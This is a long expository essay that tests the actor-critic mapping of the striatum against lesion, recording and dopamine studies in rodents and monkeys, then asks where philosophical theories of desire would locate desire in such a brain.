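One difference is that the first group used passive tasks and the second a choice task. The monkey recordings suggest that this matters, because the neurons that Nejime and colleagues had classed as value, choice and mixed all behaved like a critic when there was no choice to make. When a monkey had refused the first object and had to take the second, all three types reflected the second object's value to a similar degree. When the monkey had already accepted the first object, so that the second no longer predicted anything, they hardly responded to the second.

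But a critic should keep predicting reward during choices, because the actor learns from the critic's errors. The need to choose could explain why ventral neurons take on extra signals, but not why the state value would be weak. Value signals in the dorsal striatum also aren't limited to choices between options. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, Hori, Mimura and colleagues (2021) found that after a cue indicated the size and delay of a reward, neurons in the upper part of the monkey caudate reflected the reward's discounted value.

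The type of reward explains even less. Both mouse experiments used dopamine stimulation to create learned responses, and Campbell and colleagues also found their effect with water. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues point out that a natural reward would also have activated the dopamine cells that supply the dorsal striatum. Stimulating only the VTA should therefore have favored the accumbens, but the value signals were stronger in the dorsal striatum. Their mice had practiced the wheel task for about 35 sessions with sugar water before stimulation replaced it, so the dorsal signals may partly depend on learning from a natural reward.

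Differences between subregions are a more promising explanation. Campbell and colleagues chose to study the lateral accumbens because earlier work had found the clearest value signals there. The low figures from Pan-Vazquez and colleagues are averages for the whole accumbens, which could hide strong signals in a small area. The state-value signals that Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found in the caudoputamen were also toward its lower inner side, where input from reward-related cortex is strongest. Haber recommended defining the ventral striatum by its inputs, and by that standard this area is closer to the ventral end of the gradient than the name "caudoputamen" suggests. This would preserve the order of critic and actor along the gradient but undermine the claim that the critic is chiefly in the accumbens.

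The two experiments also measured predictions over different time spans. The odors and the tone were cues that came shortly before dopamine stimulation, and accumbens neurons responded to both. The state value in the wheel task was an expectation about the whole trial, built up over many choices. The accumbens may specialize in the value of cues, while parts of the dorsal striatum track how well things are going in general. The brain would then have at least two critics, since a critic's role includes both kinds of prediction.

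If there are several critics, they may discount delayed rewards at different rates. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes an experiment in which different tones signaled to rats that a possible reward would come after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Dopamine release suggested that rewards lost value with delay fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum. Campbell and colleagues' estimates in mice showed the opposite pattern, but the regional differences were not statistically significant.

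In the standard actor-critic, one error trains both the actor and the critic, so both must use the same discount factor. The rat result suggests that the dorsolateral striatum receives its own error, though it may still depend on the ventral striatum to develop that error. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Drug cues soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but did so in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. When the researchers damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain, the dorsolateral response never developed.

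## Tests of the dorsal striatum as actor

If the dorsal striatum is the actor, damage to it should impair both learning and choice. The two impairments are hard to tell apart, because an animal that chooses badly while part of its brain is not working may have failed to learn or may be unable to use what it learned.

### Learning with the dorsal striatum silenced

In *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007) used drugs that wear off to separate the two possibilities. Rats ran through a Y-shaped maze toward two boxes, one smelling of cocoa and the other of cumin. Entering the cocoa box earned half a piece of breakfast cereal, and the boxes changed sides unpredictably. The rats had 20 trials a day for three days of training, then 20 more on a test day. A drug given only during training had worn off by the test, so a poor test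 score meant that the rat had not learned.

The researchers used two drugs: muscimol, which silences neurons, and AP-5, which lets them fire but blocks a receptor needed for a common form of synaptic change. AP-5 should therefore stop a region from storing anything new while leaving it able to use what it has already stored. The ventral injections went mainly into the core of the nucleus accumbens, and the dorsal ones into the middle of the dorsal striatum.

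| Drug and timing | Ventral striatum | Dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol during training | Poor accuracy, with no recovery on the drug-free test | Accuracy near chance, then a large recovery on the drug-free test |
| AP-5 during training | Poor accuracy on the drug-free test | No significant effect |
| Muscimol at the test only | Slightly lower accuracy | Slightly lower accuracy |
| AP-5 at the test only | No loss of accuracy | Not tested |

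With the dorsal striatum silenced, the rats still chose correctly only 54% of the time on the third day. On the fourth day, without the drug, they scored 83%. They averaged 87% on the first five trials that day, the same as control rats, so they had not learned the task during the test itself. Another group received muscimol in the dorsal striatum on all four days and did poorly throughout, then scored 79% on a drug-free fifth day. The drug did not slow the rats' responses, so a general movement problem is unlikely to explain the poor scores.

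The silenced rats must have learned more than an association between the smell of cocoa and food. They had many chances to learn that association, since the experimenters moved a rat to the cocoa box after every mistake and let it eat there. To test whether the association alone would make rats choose cocoa in the maze, Atallah and colleagues placed untrained rats directly in the boxes, with food only in the cocoa box. Rats with this experience lingered in the cocoa box, so they had learned the association. But when such rats first ran the maze, they chose cocoa on only 55% of the first five trials, which was not reliably better than chance.

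### Why the researchers proposed a director

Most of the ventral results are what we would expect from losing a critic, except that silencing the ventral striatum during the test made trained rats less accurate. A critic that only trains an actor is no longer needed after training, as the example of deleting the critic showed.

The results from the dorsal striatum fit an actor less well. In the standard account, an actor's synapses change when cortical input, the neuron's own firing and dopamine coincide. Silenced neurons cannot fire, so their synapses should not have changed, and the rats should have had to start from scratch when the silencing drug wore off. Some other learning rule might let synapses on silent neurons change through input alone, but AP-5 should have blocked that kind of learning too, and it had no significant effect on learning. AP-5 did slow the rats' responses, so it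 was active.

Atallah and colleagues therefore called the ventral striatum a "director". A director learns what the task requires and guides the actor during each choice but, unlike a critic, does not train it. In their scheme, the dorsal striatum is an actor that carries out choices but does not learn them, and the dopamine system is the critic. They suggest that the director could influence the dorsal striatum through the orbitofrontal cortex or through the dopamine cells that supply the dorsal striatum, but they tested neither route.

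Later work found that stimulating the ventral striatum of monkeys alters decisions in progress, which is consistent with the ventral striatum acting as a director. However, Nejime and colleagues point out that their task could not show whether ventral choice signals concerned the option the monkey wanted or the action needed to get it. A director might supply either signal, but only the second would specify what the dorsal striatum should do.

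The director theory also has to explain why silencing either region at the test had such a small effect. If the ventral striatum stored the rule and the dorsal striatum carried it out, losing either should have reduced the rats to guessing. A weak dose cannot explain the dorsal result, because the same dose had kept rats near chance during training. Atallah and colleagues suggest that by the fourth day the cortex had its own copy of the rule. Through Hebbian learning, cortical connections may strengthen whenever the same smell and response occur together, whatever the outcome. Rats whose dorsal striatum was silenced during training could not have formed this copy, because they never chose consistently. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure or manipulate the cortex.

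Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2018) developed a similar idea in *A Computational Model of Dual Competition*. In their model, the basal ganglia learn from reward while the cortex learns from repetition, and control gradually passes to the cortex. If something blocks the output of the basal ganglia, choices become random, but the striatum still learns from their outcomes. The researchers report that an experiment on monkeys confirmed this prediction of hidden learning.

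In that case, an actor in the striatum could have done the learning, because only its output was blocked. A recovery like the rats' can therefore be compatible with a dorsal actor. It counts against one in Atallah and colleagues' experiment only because they interfered with the dorsal striatum itself.

Their conclusion that the dorsal striatum plays no part in learning is still too broad, because they injected only one part of it. AP-5 in the rear of the dorsomedial striatum prevents rats from learning which action brings which outcome. In *Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning*, rats with dorsomedial damage had trouble when the correct side changed, although they could remember a reversal they had learned. Dorsolateral damage did not impair reversal learning.

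### Goal-directed action and habit

The clearest evidence that these two dorsal regions do different jobs comes from outcome devaluation, the test for planners in which a reward loses its value. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Christopher Adams. He trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the reward. Finally, he returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

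Withholding the reward is essential to the test. If the rats had received the now unpleasant food after each press, even a simple actor would have learned to press less. Without the food, an actor's preference for pressing can fall only as fast as it would for any rat that stops getting food. Moderately trained rats pressed less than this decline can explain, so they must have used what they knew about the outcome. Psychologists call such behavior goal-directed, and call an action a habit if it continues despite devaluation.

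In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, rats learned to press two levers for two different outcomes. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum before training made their pressing insensitive to devaluation and to contingency degradation, in which the experimenter delivers an outcome whether or not the rat acts. The damaged rats could still press the levers, but their choices did not depend on what each lever would bring.

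Damage to the dorsolateral striatum has the opposite effect. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose that was available only at intervals. Such schedules tend to produce habits, perhaps because pressing faster brings little extra reward. After the sucrose lost its value, normal rats kept pressing, while rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less.

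The dorsal striatum therefore contributes to at least two ways of choosing. Habits that depend on its dorsolateral part resemble the choices of a standard actor, while behavior that depends on its dorsomedial part is closer to a planner's. Someone who reaches for a glass of water because they are thirsty may rely more on the dorsomedial part, while someone who takes a sip every night at bedtime, thirsty or not, may rely more on the dorsolateral part.

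Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the dorsal striatum has access to planning. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, two monkeys made choices, and each choice usually led to one second stage but occasionally to another. After an unusual transition, the values that caudate neurons assigned to the options flipped. A learner that only strengthens rewarded choices would not make this change, but a planner would, because an outcome reached by an unusual route is better evidence about the option that normally leads there.

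Some researchers propose a separate critic for each kind of behavior. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* proposes that the shell of the accumbens evaluates outcomes for the dorsomedial planner and the core does so for the dorsolateral habit system. The critics would still be in the ventral striatum, but the dorsal striatum would not be a single actor.

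It is unclear which system the rats in the cocoa experiment used. The injections probably affected both dorsal regions, and the researchers did not test whether the rats would stop choosing cocoa if the cereal lost its value. Atallah and colleagues suggest that habits may be stored outside the basal ganglia. This is hard to reconcile with the effects of dorsolateral damage on lever pressing, but the cocoa and lever-pressing experiments may have involved different kinds of habit.

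### Values and commands across three regions

Recordings give less clear evidence than lesions do. Ito and Doya (2015), in *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, reanalyzed recordings from seven rats that poked their noses into a left or right hole for sugar pellets. The probability of a pellet was 90% on one side and 50% on the other, or 50% and 10%, and these probabilities changed once a rat had come to favor the better side.

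The ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum all carried action values. Signals for state value and for the value of the rat's chosen action were mainly in the ventral and dorsomedial regions. An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that, just before the rat moved, the dorsolateral striatum carried information about the coming action at least as strongly as the dorsomedial striatum. If the critic were simply ventral and the actor dorsal, the dorsomedial striatum would not carry state values and the ventral striatum would not carry action values.

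Koszeghy and Passecker interpret these recordings as evidence for their hierarchy of goals, strategies and actions. Ventral activity was strongest at the start of a trial and reflected whether the rat was free to choose or had to follow an instruction. Dorsomedial action values were more prominent when the rat had a choice. Dorsolateral activity distinguished left from right and peaked just before the movement, even when the rat was repeating its previous choice. On this reading, the dorsolateral striatum is the most actor-like of the three regions, although it may send the final command rather than make the decision.

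Ito and Doya also found that a "finite state" model predicted the rats' choices better than action values did. The model has eight internal states, each with its own probability of going left, and it moves between them depending on the last action and whether that action was rewarded. A simple two-state example is to repeat the last choice after a win and switch after a loss. Such a rule is a policy that depends on memory and requires no prediction of reward.

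The table shows how many neurons reflected each model's quantities in the half second before the rat entered a hole. "Value" includes state values, action values and the value of the chosen action.

| What the neuron reflected | Dorsolateral (204 neurons) | Dorsomedial (112) | Ventral (138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 6.9% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Finite-state strategy only | 8.8% | 22.3% | 14.5% |
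| Both | 2.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% |

In total, 23% of ventral neurons reflected the finite-state strategy, compared with 11% of dorsolateral neurons. If these signals represent a policy, the policy is not confined to the dorsal striatum. But the model describes the rats' behavior without explaining how they acquired it. Ito and Doya speculate that rats first choose by value and later develop a habit-like routine that imitates those choices.

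### Neurons that only seem to encode value

Researchers usually identify value neurons by looking for firing that follows the action values from a learning model. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that this method can find value neurons where there are none.

One reason is that a neuron's firing rate can drift slowly over a session independently of the task, and action values also change slowly as the animal learns. Two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by chance. The usual statistical test treats every trial as independent evidence, so it counts the same coincidence many times.

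Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when fewer than 10% should have passed by chance. The researchers then compared real recordings with action values from a simulated task the animals had never performed. The analysis still classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats as action-value neurons. Recording more trials does not solve the problem, because the drift remains while the test's estimate of uncertainty shrinks.

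A better test is whether a neuron's firing follows the action values from its own session more closely than those from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings from the rat accumbens and ventral pallidum, a region that receives input from the accumbens, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. This result concerns ventral areas, but many studies of the dorsal striatum used similar methods. Ito and Doya's analysis allowed for a steady increase or decrease in firing, but not for random drift. The analysis of the 2025 caudoputamen recordings did correct for drift.

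Besides the problem of drift, a neuron that encodes policy can look as if it encodes value. Suppose a neuron's firing reflects the probability of going left. This probability rises when the left option improves and falls when the right option improves, so the firing should be related to both action values, in opposite directions. In noisy data, the analysis may detect only one of these relations, and the neuron will look as if it encodes the value of a single action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a REINFORCE learner, which has no action values, and the analysis classified 38% of its policy neurons as action-value neurons.

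This second mistake could support the idea that the dorsal striatum is the actor, since some of its apparent value neurons might really encode a policy. Some evidence counts against this reading. In the simulation, another 14% of the policy neurons showed both relations and so appeared to encode the difference between the two values. Strait and colleagues point out that such difference signals were conspicuously absent from the dorsal striatum in an earlier study by Samejima and colleagues. If the action-value neurons in that study had really encoded policy, some difference signals should probably have appeared too.

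### Mixtures of value and policy

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) used stricter tests to reanalyze their recordings from 27 rats choosing between the arms of a maze and three monkeys choosing between rewards with different delays. One test, proposed by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, compared each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. Others compared the real neural activity with artificial activity that had the same slow fluctuations.

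Most of the value signals were still detected. In the two seconds before the rats could move off to choose, action values were present in the ventral and dorsomedial striatum, several areas of frontal cortex and the hippocampus. The strictest test found them in fewer areas, but it may have been too strict, because different sessions had similar sequences of reward probabilities. In the dorsolateral striatum, however, even the older, more lenient methods found no more action-value neurons than expected by chance.

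Few neurons encoded action value alone. Shin and colleagues used the sum of the two action values as a proxy for state value, and the difference between them as a proxy for policy. Depending on the brain area, 26–63% of the action-value neurons also encoded the sum, and 13–43% also encoded the difference. No more than 23% in any area encoded only an action value. Individual neurons seem to carry these signals in varying proportions rather than form separate groups for value and policy.

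In rats, however, signals for the sum were stronger in the ventral striatum than in either dorsal region, and in monkeys they were stronger there than in the caudate. The monkey result is especially useful because the values changed randomly from trial to trial, so slow drift could not be mistaken for a value signal. A critic should carry state value, so these results support a gradient from critic-like to actor-like activity. But they cannot show that the dorsal neurons encode a policy, because the difference between action values rises and falls with the probability of choosing an action.

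The dorsolateral striatum looks less like a pure actor after the animal has chosen. Shin and colleagues found signals there for the value of the chosen action around the time of the outcome. Her, Huh and colleagues (2016), in *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum*, found other value signals at the same stage. In the second study, three rats chose the left or right arm of a maze, then had to return to the opposite end to find out whether they would get water. For about two seconds, they had no external cue to which arm they had chosen, so they had to remember it to learn from the outcome.

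Information about the rat's choice appeared first in the dorsomedial striatum and later in the dorsolateral striatum. Around the time of the outcome, 20.7% of dorsolateral neurons reflected an action value, compared with 9.0% of dorsomedial neurons. Slow drift might have inflated both figures, but it does not readily explain why the dorsolateral signals grew as the rat approached the reward site and faded about a second after the rat learned the outcome.

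The dorsolateral striatum thus had the choice, the action values and the reward available together, as a Q-learner needs to update an action's value. A standard actor would not need the action values. Her and colleagues note that the same signals could also help strengthen a stimulus-response habit, so they do not show that the region works like a Q-learner.

### A policy learned by repetition

The best evidence for a store of actions without reward values comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. An actor there would be unusual, because the dopamine signal the tail receives does not carry the usual reward prediction error.

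Other studies find less contrast between regions. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, found surprisingly similar dopamine activity in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum as mice made decisions. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* reports that dopamine cells supplying the dorsomedial striatum reflect both the value of the chosen action and the direction of movement. The value signal did not explain the movement signal, so these cells seem to carry two kinds of information.

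Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to a port on the left or right for a reward. They proposed that dopamine in the tail signals an action prediction error:

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted that action

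The error is 1, for the action taken, minus the mouse's prediction of that action, so the formula does not include reward. If a mouse goes left half the time when it hears low tones, and has learned to predict this, going left produces an error of 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time and has learned to predict that, the error falls to 0.1. Using this error to update the prediction strengthens whatever the mouse tends to do in that situation.

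Dopamine in the tail of the striatum behaved as the formula predicts. It rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and this rise shrank as the mouse learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning. The rise was smaller when the mouse had just made the same response to the same sound, and larger when unfamiliar white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change dopamine in the tail, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to them like a reward prediction error.

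The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice left the central port. Over a session, the mice became more likely to respond to that sound with the movement that had been paired with stimulation. They were no more likely to make that movement on the stimulated trial, so the dopamine had reinforced the response without triggering it. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. When mice chose freely, with no sound to guide them, stimulating the tail did not bias their choices, but stimulating the ventral striatum did.

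Such a system cannot learn a rewarded task by itself, because a mouse that begins by guessing would only strengthen its tendency to guess. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, an ordinary actor and critic first learn which response brings reward. As the mouse repeats that response, the tail learns it too, which speeds up learning. The actor's preferences then fade when reward errors become small, leaving the tail in control. This fading is an assumption, which the researchers chose to fit earlier findings about the striatum.

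Two experiments support the idea that control passes to the tail of the striatum as mice learn. Inhibiting neurons there had no significant effect early in training but increasingly affected choices once mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. In expert mice, silencing the tail with muscimol impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

The tail is also an exception to Atallah and colleagues' claim about the dorsal striatum. AP-5 in the tail impaired learning but left expert performance intact, as expected if the region stores what the mouse learns. The studies used different species and tasks, but the simplest explanation is that the injections in rats reached a different part of the striatum.

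The habit stored in the tail is "value-free" in the sense that reward did not train it directly, but it usually began as a way to get reward, so it preserves the results of earlier evaluation. Dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, such as loud sounds. Greenstreet and colleagues observed this in the same mice, although stimulating dopamine there did not make the mice avoid anything. Separate groups of dopamine cells might carry the signals for threat and for action.

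### Is any region a pure actor?

A pure actor would not predict reward. Its activity might show which action is preferable, but not how much reward to expect overall. It also would not predict the outcome of each action, so devaluing an outcome would not by itself change its preferences. It would still have to learn from reward prediction errors, because the critic uses them to train it.

The dorsomedial striatum fails this test. Its neurons carry state and action values, and an animal needs it to adjust its behavior at once when an outcome loses value. The dorsolateral striatum comes closer, because it supports habits and shows little sign of action values before a choice, but it carries value signals around the outcome. The tail of the striatum seems to lack reward values and stores the kind of policy an actor would need, but it learns that policy without reward prediction errors, in a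 way that the actor-critic algorithm does not include.

These recordings do not rule out a separable actor in the striatum. Neurons in a region may receive value signals from elsewhere without storing values themselves, and a recording cannot distinguish received values from stored ones. The dorsal value signals might also come from striosomes, while neurons in the surrounding matrix act as a purer actor, but none of these recordings separated the two compartments.

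The division may instead run between types of neuron. In *Distinct roles of striatal direct and indirect pathways in value-based decision making*, inactivating striatal neurons with D1 receptors impaired the use of values to select actions, while inactivating those with D2 receptors impaired the learning of values. These conclusions depend on fitting a learning model to the animals' choices. If they are right, selecting actions and learning values are partly separate processes that depend on different neurons lying side by side.

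## What each theory of desire would find in an actor-critic brain

If the ventral-dorsal mapping were exactly right, despite the evidence against it, the ventral striatum would store only state values, the dorsal striatum would store only a policy, and dopamine would carry the prediction error to both. We would then know what each part does when a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water, but not which part contains the desire, because theories of desire disagree about which job makes something a desire.

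Besides the actor and the critic, the desire could be in the source of reward, which supplies r in the error formula, or in the prediction error, δ.

### The reward theory

Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), built a theory of moral psychology on it. On this theory, to desire something is "to constitute" it "as a reward". A reward in this sense need not be pleasant or earned, as long as representing it drives the right kind of learning.

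*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes Juan, a novice dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. His partner smiles and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and Juan desired either the smile or something it stood for, such as his partner's approval.

The theory covers only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Wanting to catch a bus to get to work is an instrumental desire, and Arpaly and Schroeder treat it as a product of an intrinsic desire and a belief about means. They also focus mainly on standing desires. Juan can want approval while he is asleep, because his brain is still organized so that a representation of approval would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares this organization to a light bulb connected to a switch.

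According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder identified intrinsic desires with representations in two parts of the brain. Those involving the orbitofrontal cortex concern things in the outside world, while those in the lateral hypothalamus concern how close the body is to its target levels of blood sugar, salt and so on. He counted both as desires because they can send signals to the dopamine cells of the midbrain.

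In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Schroeder adds that the ventral basal ganglia appear to calculate expected reward. He calls these expectations "gut-level" because they can differ from what a person consciously believes. The motor part of the basal ganglia controls the release of actions.

The reward theory's account of the brain closely matches the actor-critic model. The orbitofrontal cortex and hypothalamus supply the reward r, the ventral striatum supplies the value prediction V, dopamine carries the prediction error δ, and the motor basal ganglia hold the policy. The theory places desire in the source of r, which is an input to the critic's learning, rather than in the critic's learned prediction or the policy.

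Deleting parts of the learner makes the difference clearer. If either V or the actor's preferences disappear, a drink still sends a reward of 1 into the error calculation, so the learner still treats the drink as a reward. But if drinking starts to produce a reward of zero and everything else stays the same, then according to the theory the learner no longer desires the drink, although it will go on predicting value and reaching for glasses until new errors correct both habits. A fully expected drink also produces an error of zero, but this doesn't count against the desire, because the reward is still there and the prediction only cancels it in the calculation.

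The mapping of the critic onto the striatum concerns the critic's adaptive part, which learns to predict. Barto called the source of reward the critic's fixed part, so the reward theory could be said to put desire in the critic, but not in the part that the mapping concerns. If Schroeder is right about the anatomy, most of what makes water desirable to a thirsty person lies outside the striatum.

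In the 2004 version of his theory, Schroeder classed desires for food as instrumental because they rise and fall with appetite, and held that they serve a standing desire for the body's internal balance. The same reasoning oddly implies that the thirsty person wants water only as a means to that balance. The reviewer objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants something besides internal balance for its own sake. Schroeder could drop his claim about food and keep the theory, because the orbitofrontal cortex might treat the taste of the roll as a reward too.

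Schroeder's chapter describes how a source of reward could help explain a movement such as reaching. The brain constantly prepares movements in response to perceptions and thoughts, and many of these movements are incompatible. Seeing a friend, for example, may lead it to prepare both a hug and a handshake. The motor basal ganglia suppress all these movements by default and release only some of them.

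On Schroeder's account, seeing a new book in your office prepares you to reach for it and makes your reward system send dopamine to the motor basal ganglia. The dopamine strengthens the strongest patterns of activity there and weakens the others, which releases the reaching movement. Schroeder therefore gives dopamine an immediate effect on action that the standard actor-critic lacks, since its prediction error affects action only by training the policy.

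### Received reward or expected reward

This route has a timing problem, because no reward has arrived yet when the book or the glass comes into view. In the algorithm's terms, r is zero, and the burst of dopamine comes from a rise in the critic's prediction.

Pober concludes that desires must be states that predict reward. The most typical effect of a desire is to make someone try to get something they don't yet have, and brain activity that registers a received reward comes too late to cause this. In his revised theory, to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. This small change moves desire from the source of reward into the critic.

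Two of Pober's examples show the difference. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a candy bar he loved as a child, but he finds it much too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge had desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the candy bar. Its defenders can say that each wanted a certain taste and was mistaken about which food had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the candy bar, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

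Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, arguing that a desire, unlike a prediction, cannot be false because it isn't a claim about how the world will be. Pober replies that the difference lies in how we use the two states. Someone can both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be, and both states represent the same sunny day. If the day turns out cloudy, the person should give up the belief, but the desire would give them a reason to change the weather if they could.

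Pober's reply shows that a desire could have the content of a prediction, but it also makes it harder to place desire in a pure critic. A critic revises its predictions to match what happens, as we should revise a belief. It does not use them to change what happens, because the actor selects actions. If beliefs and desires differ in how they are used, V looks more like a belief about reward than a desire for it.

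The choice between the two theories affects how we should judge people with addictions. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve blame for acts that come from bad intrinsic desires or from a lack of good ones. Research that Pober cites suggests that addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how much reward the drugs will bring. On the original theory, this error partly excuses the behavior because it adds motivation without adding desire. The revised theory removes this excuse because it counts the inflated prediction itself as the desire.

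### Objections to the reward theory

A *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *In Praise of Desire* questions whether even the original theory excuses addicted people. Arpaly and Schroeder attribute addictive behavior partly to habit and partly to cravings out of proportion to the underlying desire. The reviewer answers that people can often stop a tic once they notice it, but not an addiction, and that cruelty does not become more excusable when it becomes habitual. A craving may simply be how a strong desire works when unsatisfied. If so, the theory implies that addicted people have very strong desires for drugs, and any excuse for them must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how hard such desires are to control.

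The same reviewer grants that all desires may need dopamine to affect action, but denies that they must therefore be in the reward system. Rats engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. People with Parkinson's disease lose motivation to act. These facts might show only that dopamine turns desires into action. Desires that come from judging what would be best could still originate elsewhere.

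Schroeder's chapter in Lauria and Deonna is relevant to this objection. He argues that judgments cannot produce ordinary actions without help from the reward system, and considers two ways they might. They could override the suppression from the motor basal ganglia, as seems to happen in Tourette syndrome, whose tics feel alien to the people who have them. Or they could use connections already stored in the motor basal ganglia, but that would be acting from habit. Typical deliberate action resembles neither tics nor habits. This is a good argument that the reward system contributes to such action, which the reviewer had already granted, but it does not show that the reward system contains the desire.

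Another objection is that the theory allows desires in a creature that by nature cannot move or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to accept, since we ordinarily think of desires in terms of actions and feelings. Arpaly and Schroeder reply by comparing desire to water. People knew water by its familiar features before they discovered that it was H2O, and something else could have those features without being water. Similarly, desire might be whatever in the brain causes the familiar actions, feelings and thoughts, even if it could exist without causing them.

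The comparison works only if one kind of thing causes all these effects. Pober, who favors the same method, acknowledges that researchers have questioned whether the structures Schroeder named compute reward.

Separating desire from its effects also gives the reward theory an advantage. A sleepy parent may do less for a child than a wide-awake one without caring less about the child's welfare. If the strength of a desire were the strength of a tendency to act, it would seem to fall whenever the parent got tired. On the reward theory, it can stay the same because it depends on how much learning the child's welfare would drive.

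### Action and habit

Action-based theories suggest that desire is in the dorsal striatum. In the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about, and if the dorsal striatum is the actor, it stores these dispositions. Once learning has stopped, removing the critic would not change any choice, so on this view the critic helps produce the desire but is not part of it.

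But a policy can keep producing an action after its result has stopped mattering to the animal, as when rats go on pressing a lever for sucrose that has lost its value. The simplest theory implies that these rats still desire the sucrose. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Quinn thought that this man did not want the radios on. Similarly, Schroeder rejects action-based theories mainly because habits and intentions also produce actions, so producing actions cannot be what makes something a desire.

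Schroeder cites an experiment showing that habits can be separate from what people know. The participants learned by trial and error whether visual patterns predicted rain or shine. People with amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy people, although they could not remember the training. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the training normally but stayed close to chance. Schroeder holds that connections within the motor basal ganglia store habits of this kind. If the dorsal striatum stores only such habits, on his view it stores no desires.

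The more common action-based theory, which requires the action to depend on what one *believes* will work, excludes the rats' habit and almost everything else in a pure actor. A preference, H(s, a), links a situation to an action without representing any outcome, so it can't combine with a belief about how to get water. If the glass is out of reach, a person who wants water will look for another one or ask for help, whereas an actor with a strong preference for reaching will keep reaching until experience changes the preference.

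Other philosophers say that a desire need only have the *function* of bringing about its own satisfaction. Learning strengthened the preference for reaching because reaching led to water, so the preference's function might be to get water. By the same reasoning, the rats' preference for pressing might still have the function of getting sucrose after sucrose loses its value, because the preference's history has not changed. Action theorists must therefore either accept that some unwanted habits are desires or look for desire in a system that represents outcomes.

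### Pleasure

Most pleasure-based theories would place desire outside both the actor and the critic. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, analyzes desiring something as being disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. A thirsty person's desire for a glass of water would then require a system for imagining the water and a system for feeling pleasure, and state values and action preferences don't provide either. Schroeder thinks that pleasure depends on part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, although the reviewer of his 2004 book found the evidence for that location weak.

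The philosopher Carolyn Morillo came much closer to the mapping by identifying pleasure with the reward system's release of dopamine, and desires with episodes of pleasure. If dopamine carries the prediction error, desire would be the signal that reaches both the actor and the critic, not something either stores. This fits the timing of desire, since the dopamine burst comes when the glass appears. But a fully expected drink produces no burst when it arrives, so on this view it should bring no pleasure then, which is hard to believe.

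### Desire as valuation

Some philosophers connect desire with value in the sense used in reinforcement learning. Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, defends a "valuational" theory, on which desiring something means attributing reward or expected value to it through brain processes that need not be conscious.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses making coffee to explain the difference between reward and expected value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. The reward theory covers only the intrinsic desire for coffee, while the valuational theory also covers the instrumental desire to grind the beans.

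For the thirsty person, drinking is like having the coffee, and holding the glass is like having ground the beans. On the valuational theory, either reward or expected value is enough for a desire, so the person has two desires, one in the source of reward and one in the critic, rather than one desire spread across both.

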